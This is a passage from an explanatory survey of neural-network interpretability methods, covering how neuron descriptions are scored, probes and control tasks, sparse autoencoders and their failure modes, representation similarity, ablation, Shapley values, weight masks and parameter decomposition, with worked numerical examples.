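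Other systems use other scores, many of which are high for bad descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that also fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that also activate the neuron.

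| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the overly broad description "animal" scores as well on recall as "pet" does, and the overly narrow "dog" scores as well on precision. People who judge a description by looking only at a neuron's top examples are measuring recall, so this very common check favours overly broad descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making the concept labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

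One measure that fails is AUC, the chance that the neuron is more active on a random picture that fits the description than on one that doesn't. Suppose the pet neuron is tested on 1,000 pictures, of which two show dogs, one a cat and the rest other animals. The description "dog" has an AUC of 0.9995 even though the neuron also responds to the cat, because it is inactive on the other 997 pictures. The correlation is 0.82, which reveals the mistake.

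*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes what a neuron in an image network responds to by having a language model propose a concept and an image generator draw it. The language model then proposes a better concept based on how strongly the neuron responds to the drawings. In one case the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". Across six combinations of network and training data, LINE's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.93 to 0.97, but their correlation with the neurons' activations was only 0.03 to 0.08. The high AUC alone is weak evidence that the descriptions are precise, although some of the gap may come from errors in the separate model that judged how well each image fitted the description.

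Correlation can also mislead when the test data are unrepresentative. Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron, and their files list the strongly activating ones first. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried a rule that ignores both the description and the text, and predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere. On 400 neurons this rule scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. A modest score on this mixture is therefore weak evidence about whether a description is right. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 used any such shortcut, and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which gave it an advantage.

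The descriptions do carry information, however. Chen also tested descriptions of 49 SAE features on ordinary text, cut at random points so that position couldn't help with prediction. A commercial model's predictions scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. Comparing a score with a shuffled control seems much more informative than reporting the score alone.

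### Synthesising an input that excites a neuron

Researchers can also construct an input that strongly activates a neuron instead of searching for one. Feature synthesis starts with random pixels, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. This can reveal responses to inputs that no dataset contains.

Without further constraints, the optimised image often looks like noise. Suppose a first-layer neuron in the small classifier has a bias of zero and a weight of 1 on each of 24 pixels that form an arc. Its other 1,000 weights are scattered at random, half of them +0.05 and half −0.05. In an ordinary photograph, the contributions of these small weights roughly cancel out. But the optimiser can turn every pixel with a positive weight white and every other pixel black, which gives an activation of 24 + 500 × 0.05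 = 49. More than half of this activation comes from the randomly scattered white pixels, which make the arc hard to see.

Regularisation discourages such images by subtracting a penalty from the quantity being maximised:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If R(x) measures differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, the speckle adds more to the penalty than to the activation. The synthesised image then depends on both the neuron and the researcher's idea of a natural image.

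Newer methods search over the text prompts of an image generator instead of over pixels. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, optimising pixels directly often produced unrealistic images that were hard to interpret. A generator produces more natural images, but only of the kinds of things it has learned to produce, which brings back some of the dependence on a dataset that synthesis was meant to avoid.

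Räuker and colleagues cite a study by Borowski and colleagues, which found that natural images that strongly activate a neuron can help people predict its responses better than synthesised images do. Predicting responses is a better test than judging whether an image looks meaningful, because a person who has misunderstood the neuron will make wrong predictions. The study predates the newer image generators, so its finding may not apply to their images.

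### Neurons with several meanings

Much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons comes from these methods. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons in their scene classifier and judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated but whose pictures shared a visual pattern, like the neuron for vertical rails. Someone who read only the formulas might have called all 68 polysemantic. A gap in the vocabulary can therefore make a neuron with one meaning appear to have several, while looking only at top examples can hide some of a neuron's meanings.

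Language models show the same pattern. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes each meaning of a neuron separately in three open models. It found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer, and its descriptions had average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 with the activations. The number of meanings is uncertain because it depends on how strictly similar cues are grouped. NeuronScope first lists every plausible cue for a neuron, then splits the list into small pieces and groups similar pieces together.

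Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron more strictly. The neuron has to respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation has to affect the model's behaviour on both. Observing the neuron can establish only the first condition.

A neuron may appear to have one clear meaning only because of the dataset used to study it, as in the BERT example described earlier. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who reported that result in 2021, called it an "interpretability illusion". Suppose a neuron in the small classifier responds to any large dark patch. Its top examples would be black cats in a collection of pet photographs and black cars in a collection of street scenes. Two researchers who each studied one collection could wrongly conclude that the neuron detects black cats or black cars. Testing either description on new photographs from the same collection wouldn't expose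 the error, because those photographs would also lack other kinds of large dark patches.

Even a large and varied collection may not solve this problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions of SAE features, which researchers produce in the same way as descriptions of neurons. They scored the same features on two general collections of text, the Pile and C4, and the ten best-scoring features on each overlapped less than expected by chance. For three of their four measures, even a new random draw from the same collection gave a top ten with no reliable overlap. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so the problem is easy to miss. A researcher who selects the most readable features may therefore be selecting them largely by chance.

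### The case for neurons in language models

Researchers turned to SAEs in large part because of polysemantic neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Each layer of a transformer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used this mixed output, where the individual neurons are no longer separate. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, they found circuits that were about 100 times smaller.

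The main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". With a better method for ranking neurons by their influence, about 200 neurons were enough to keep the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged when all the others were fixed at their average activations. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller than those made of neurons.

They then looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for saying a capital. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

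This is strong evidence against the claim that neurons are useless as units, but it doesn't refute the evidence for polysemantic neurons. A task can depend on few neurons even if each of them takes part in many other tasks. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the other 234 may be much harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

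One neuron from this experiment shows the limits of observation. An automated system described it, based on its activations, as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". This description covers when the neuron is active but not what it does. The neuron might have helped the model name the capital, recorded that the sentence was about geography, or had no effect on the answer. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can have dataset examples that fit one description perfectly and still have no effect on the network. Arora and colleagues found out what this neuron does by scaling its activation up and down across 50 questions. In most of them, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

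## Reading information from a layer's activations

A network can spread one property across many neurons, so examining neurons one at a time may miss it. Several methods therefore read a layer's whole activation vector.

### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe, such as the day-or-night one described earlier, a researcher labels the inputs, records one layer's activation vector h for each, and trains a small model on most of these vectors to predict the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on the remaining vectors. A linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts "day" if the result is positive.

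High accuracy on the test vectors shows that the layer carries information about the label, but the probe may have done much of the computation needed to extract it. For example, a large enough probe trained on the pixels of photographs would learn to tell dogs from cats, because the pixels contain all the information needed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word should have. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If "run" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence, in the training and test data alike. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then calculated

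selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest one memorised random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to identify there.

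*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a similar control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Because the control task requires word identity, a high score can reflect a representation in which words are easy to identify, and not only a probe's capacity to memorize.

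A control is more informative when it tests for a specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and uses probes to predict whether copying a given state into another run lets the model solve the task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

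### Removing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They trained linear probes for a property, erased the directions the probes relied on, trained new probes on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the commonest label. Erasing a direction w of length 1 means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

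h′ = h − (w·h)w

As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes identified the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed performance, though six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

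BERT's accuracy was so high in these runs because its input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information may therefore matter slightly when the word is masked.

The removal method was also imprecise. To erase grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The paper then tested mean projection, which erases only one direction per class. For a finer set of 45 part-of-speech tags, this lowered word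 prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while erasing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

They did not retest phrase boundaries, but erasing too much information is unlikely to explain that result, since it should cause damage rather than hide it. A more serious limitation is that these methods erase only what a linear probe can read, so BERT could still use information about phrases that it stores in some other form.

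### Concept vectors

Mean projection finds its directions by comparing averages, and the same calculation gives the simplest kind of concept vector:

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it)

The product v·h then scores a new input for the concept. The weights of a linear probe can be used in place of v. Researchers can also calculate how fast a class score changes as h moves along v. If the score for "dog" rises as h moves along a vector for "grass", grass counts as evidence of a dog for the classifier.

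The vector depends heavily on the examples. Suppose one neuron in the small classifier outputs 2 when a photograph shows a dog, another outputs 3 when it shows grass, and both otherwise output 0. A researcher collects ten photographs of dogs, nine of them on lawns, and ten of cats, one of them on a lawn. The average activations are (2, 2.7) for dogs and (0, 0.3) for cats, so the "dog" vector, their difference, is (2, 2.4). A dog on a sofa scores 2 × 2 = 4, but a cat on a lawn scores 3 × 2.4 = 7.2. If both sets contained the same share of lawns, the vector would be (2, 0) and the cat would score 0.

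The choice of comparison also affects the vector. A neuron that responds to fur cancels out when the researcher compares dogs with cats, but it stays in the vector when the comparison is with cars, so cats then score highly for "dog". Dobrzeniecka and colleagues add that a few extreme examples can shift an average enough to point the vector in the wrong direction. A simple check is to build vectors from several sets of examples, and from random sets as a control, and see whether the results hold.

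### How sparse autoencoders work

Probes and concept vectors can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. As described earlier, it turns a layer's activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, then rebuilds x from a dictionary D:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how much reconstruction quality to give up for sparsity. As Barez and colleagues explain, the columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every zᵢ and lengthen the matching column, which would reduce the penalty without making z sparser.

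The penalty also distorts features that are present. Suppose x is exactly 2d, where d is a dictionary direction. The loss is then (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the feature's activation is 1.75 instead of 2, and a feature with a true strength below 0.25 gets an activation of zero. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z (k is commonly between 32 and 150). JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues find that no variant is best in every setting, and better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't reliably lead to better results in practice.

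In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), learned features consistently beat the baselines on automated description scores, even when the test used only randomly selected text. Later work found several ways such features can mislead.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Splitting occurs when one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might usefully split into one for investment banks and another for river banks, but it might also split into features tied to particular words, which is not an improvement. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting by checking whether a probe for a concept gets much better when it can use two SAE features instead of one. In SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it found splitting for "starts with L" but not for "starts with N".

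In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Only the second is active on "short", so someone using the first to detect S-words would miss that word.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is s + t, where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors, s represents "starts with S", and t represents whatever else distinguishes the word. Two features, one for s and one for t, reconstruct the vector exactly at strength 1 each, with a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (s + t)/√2 and strength √2 also reconstructs it exactly, but its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, even though this makes the general "starts with S" feature unreliable. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider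 and sparser SAEs. A probe can reveal absorption by responding to "short" when the "starts with S" feature does not.

Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point can also change its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful decomposition of a layer's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

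In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The difference between this average and the 30% figure is hard to interpret because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

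Switching off stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones. However, the unstable features of one SAE, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space as those of another. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, so a feature found in only one SAE may still lie in a region that both cover.

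### Features from untrained networks

If SAE features reflect what a network has learned, an SAE should find worse features in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Another language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to recognise where those features were active. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, although the gap was wider in small models.

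The text may partly explain this result. A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a direction for "serendipitous", and a language model can describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, which destroys this consistency, the scores fell to about chance.

However, features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. So a good description score cannot establish that an SAE has found something the network learned, though the result doesn't show that SAEs never do. The same doubt applies to the SAE's own training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs with parts frozen at or near random values scored almost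 as well as fully trained ones.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

By 2026 researchers had become more careful about what they claim for SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and argue that different claims about a feature need different evidence. The table summarizes their standards.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
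|---|---|---|
| The description is right | Selected examples that activate the feature | Tests on near misses and on similar features |
| The feature predicts a property | A correlation in the training data | Success on new data against a fair alternative |
| The model uses the feature | A change in behaviour without proper controls | Controlled edits and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few successful cases | Comparison with other methods, including side effects |

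Controls are particularly important for edits because an SAE never reconstructs x exactly. If a researcher changes z to z′ and replaces x with Dz′ + c, the model's behaviour reflects both the edit and the reconstruction error. Replacing x with x + D(z′ − z) instead keeps the error term and isolates the effect of the edit.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why studies disagree about whether SAEs are useful. Most of the negative results come from tasks that involve known concepts, such as detecting whether a text mentions a basketball player. SAEs often do worse than simpler methods on these tasks, which is unsurprising because an SAE's features can't contain more information than the activations they come from. These results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. The positive results come from looking for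 unknown concepts, for example by asking which properties of a news headline predict how many readers engage with it. A probe can't answer that question until someone proposes a property to test.

This distinction seems right, but it makes the failures described above more important. Someone exploring an unfamiliar model may have nothing to check a feature against, whereas someone who starts with a concept can use labelled examples. An SAE is therefore safest as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

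A standard SAE also describes only the state of a layer, not the computation that produced it. Transcoders address this by using sparse features to predict a block's output from its input. In cross-layer transcoders, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. These are still rough approximations. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced every neuron block of an 18-layer transformer with cross-layer reconstructions, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

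### Comparing two representations

Researchers sometimes want to know whether two networks represent the same inputs similarly. Matching neurons one by one is difficult because the networks may differ in the number and order of their neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by checking whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

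Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's axes, multiplying all its activations by the same number or adding a constant to a neuron makes no difference. CKA therefore ignores whether features line up with neurons. The random rotation that cost Bau and colleagues 80% of their labelled concepts would leave CKA at exactly 1.

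A small example shows a more serious weakness. Three networks represent four photographs with two neurons each:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Cat by day | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (1, −10) |
| Dog at night | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | (−1, 10) |
| Cat at night | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | (−1, −10) |

The directions along which activations vary most dominate centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, but these need not be the directions that matter for a task. For example, network B has lost the distinction between dogs and cats, yet its CKA with network A is 0.99995. Network C carries the same information as A, but their CKA is 0.02.

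This affects the evidence for universality, the claim that different networks learn similar things. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks learn similar algorithms, from a strong one, in which their internal representations also converge. Recurring attention patterns and circuits support the weak version. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures, and studies published in 2026 found that evidence fragile. If only the weak version holds, an explanation of one network may not transfer to another, even if both use similar algorithms.

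### Attention maps and decoded tokens

For one token, an attention head outputs Σ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight its attention map gives token j and vⱼ is a vector computed from that token's representation. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence, because the vectors differ in length. If a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "not" a weight of 0.1, but their vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, then the weighted vectors have lengths 0.09 for "the" and 0.5 for "not". In later layers, each position also holds information from other tokens, so a head that attends to a word may retrieve information that came from elsewhere in the sentence.

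Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a model's decisions. One argument that it doesn't is that different attention maps can produce the same output. If two tokens have the same vector v, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. One possible reply is that the actual weights were still part of the computation, even if other weights would have given the same result. Both points can be true. An attention map correctly describes one step of the computation, but an intervention is needed to show whether that step affected the answer.

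Researchers can also decode a transformer's intermediate activations as words. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from partway through the model, which gives a ranking of possible next tokens at that depth. Early layers may store information in a form that the final step can't read, so a meaningless ranking doesn't show that the information is absent. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a translation for each layer, but the translation, like a probe, may compute part of the result itself instead of reading it from the layer.

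Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. Barez and colleagues report that in one study, researchers could solve standard benchmarks for these descriptions without access to the activations of the model under study. In another study, AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that saw only its transcripts.

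## Removing or altering parts of a trained network

Probes and SAEs do not show whether the rest of the network uses the information they find. Researchers test this by changing part of the network and running it again. If the output stays the same, the part may still matter, because another part may have compensated for the change.

### Ablating single neurons

A neuron that responds to only one class looks important, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether it is. They measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class:

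selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1. They then fixed each neuron's activation at zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a classifier of handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the rise in loss (0.095). In a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less.

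Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show the damage. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. More than half the neurons in the same layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

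Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls mainly hurt classification of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will produce some large drops by chance, but chance doesn't explain why the affected classes match what the removed neurons respond to.

The two results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, but selectivity is still an unreliable guide to importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop as significant but fairly weak (about 0.22 in magnitude), because many selective neurons were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, and instead discourages selectivity during training to see how well the network does.

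The value that replaces the activation matters too. If a neuron outputs between 4 and 6 on every real photograph, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input it never received in training, and the damage may come from that unfamiliar input. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their averages did more harm than fixing them at zero, even though the average seems safer. The reason may be that many neurons usually output zero. A neuron that outputs 10 on a tenth of the photographs and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, which it never outputs.

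### Neurons that back each other up

Suppose two neurons both detect dogs, and the network needs only one of them to recognise a dog. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The table compares this backup pair with a pair in which the network needs both neurons. A score of 1 means that the network recognises the dog.

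| Neurons left on | Backup pair | Pair that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One of them | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the states of the other neurons. Start with every neuron off, switch them on one by one, and credit each with the improvement when its turn comes. Then average over all possible orders. In the backup pair, whichever neuron comes on first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages ½. For n neurons, the value of neuron i is

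φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of the other neurons, V(S) is the network's performance with only S switched on, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

Shapley values don't distinguish the backup pair from the pair that needs both neurons. When both are needed, the neuron that comes on second gets all the credit, so each again averages ½. But an engineer who wants to stop the network recognising dogs has to remove both neurons of the backup pair and only one of the other pair. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same arithmetic, with whole models in place of neurons, to prove that Shapley values can't detect redundancy.

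Exact Shapley values cannot be computed for a large network because the number of sets of neurons doubles with every neuron. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated them by sampling random orders of the neurons and concentrating on those that might be among the most important. They tested this on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (the convolutional counterpart of neurons). Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

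A few filters matter enormously, but their scores don't show what they do. A filter that every class depends on will score highly even if it has nothing to do with any concept a person would name. Calculating the scores also involves switching off large parts of the network, which takes it further from normal operation than removing one neuron does.

### Masks over weights

Neurons may be too coarse a unit, since two tasks can pass through the same neuron using different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for the weights that serve a particular subtask. They froze the trained weights and gave each weight wᵢ an on/off switch bᵢ, which is on with probability σ(lᵢ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and lᵢ is the only thing that training can change. The network runs with wᵢbᵢ in place of wᵢ, and training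 minimises

loss on the subtask + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every switch towards off, so only weights needed for the subtask should stay on. Each switch starts with a 90% chance of being on, and at the end the researchers keep the weights whose switches have a more than 50% chance of being on. The switches have only two values because a mask that could rescale weights might build a new function.

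One experiment used a network that adds two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. The efficient solution is to learn addition once and use it for both. The table gives the accuracy of a plain feedforward network after the researchers trained a mask on the first sum alone.

| Weights left on | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those kept for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
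| All the others | 20% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues found that a network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. The separation was even clearer in a recurrent network. But when a network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. The researchers conclude that networks specialise but don't tend to reuse weights, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They suggest that routing different data to the same place is hard for networks to learn.

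Image classifiers had specialised weights as well. When the researchers removed the weights needed only to recognise aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

Choosing which of thousands of weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask, like a large probe, might create an ability that the network didn't use. The last row of the table is therefore better evidence. Removing the weights stops the network from computing one sum but not the other, which is hard to explain unless the network was relying on those weights. *Break It Down* (2023) applies the same pair of tests to networks trained on a rule with two conditions, such as one shape being inside another and touching it, and reports evidence that networks can handle the conditions in separate subnetworks.

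### Splitting weights into components

To use a mask, someone must choose the subtask, and the mask can't split a single weight between two subtasks. Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts of a network without either restriction. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training encodes them there.

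The method began in January 2025 with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which split a network into components that were each as large as the whole network. That took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead split each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation vector x points along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. Suppose v₁ is a direction for dogs and v₂ is a perpendicular direction for cars. When x represents only a dog, v₂·x is zero, so the second piece outputs nothing and the researcher can delete it for that input. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed on any one input.

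The unnecessary pieces have to be removable in any combination, not only all together. If one piece adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged even though each piece affects it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, enforced this requirement with an adversary that searches for the most damaging partial removals. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, their method produced 9,972 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text.

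How well those 205 account for the model depends heavily on what happens to the rest. In the table, "training recovered" is the share of training the original model had completed when it was as good as the altered one.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
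| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The result is much worse when an adversary chooses which pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its attack and 40.2 after 320. Removing the right combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces can therefore ruin the model's output. They don't think a decomposition should resist every such attack, because an adversary can also exploit faint noise from parts that play no real role. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough.

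Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, handled a somewhat larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its word embeddings, by decomposing only what it uses for chosen inputs. One large component holds everything else. For the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", usually completed with "np" and "pd", they found 248 subcomponents. Swapping the output directions of two pairs made the model complete each prompt with the other's abbreviation, while most other text was almost unaffected. This is impressive because training didn't optimise for such swaps and the researchers tried only those two pairs.

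The choice of inputs mattered a great deal. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on the two prompts without ordinary text alongside, the subcomponents reproduced the right answers, but removing them damaged the model's performance on unrelated text. They acknowledge that short memorised phrases are also an easy target. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but these models are about the size of GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019.

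### Activation patching and its approximation

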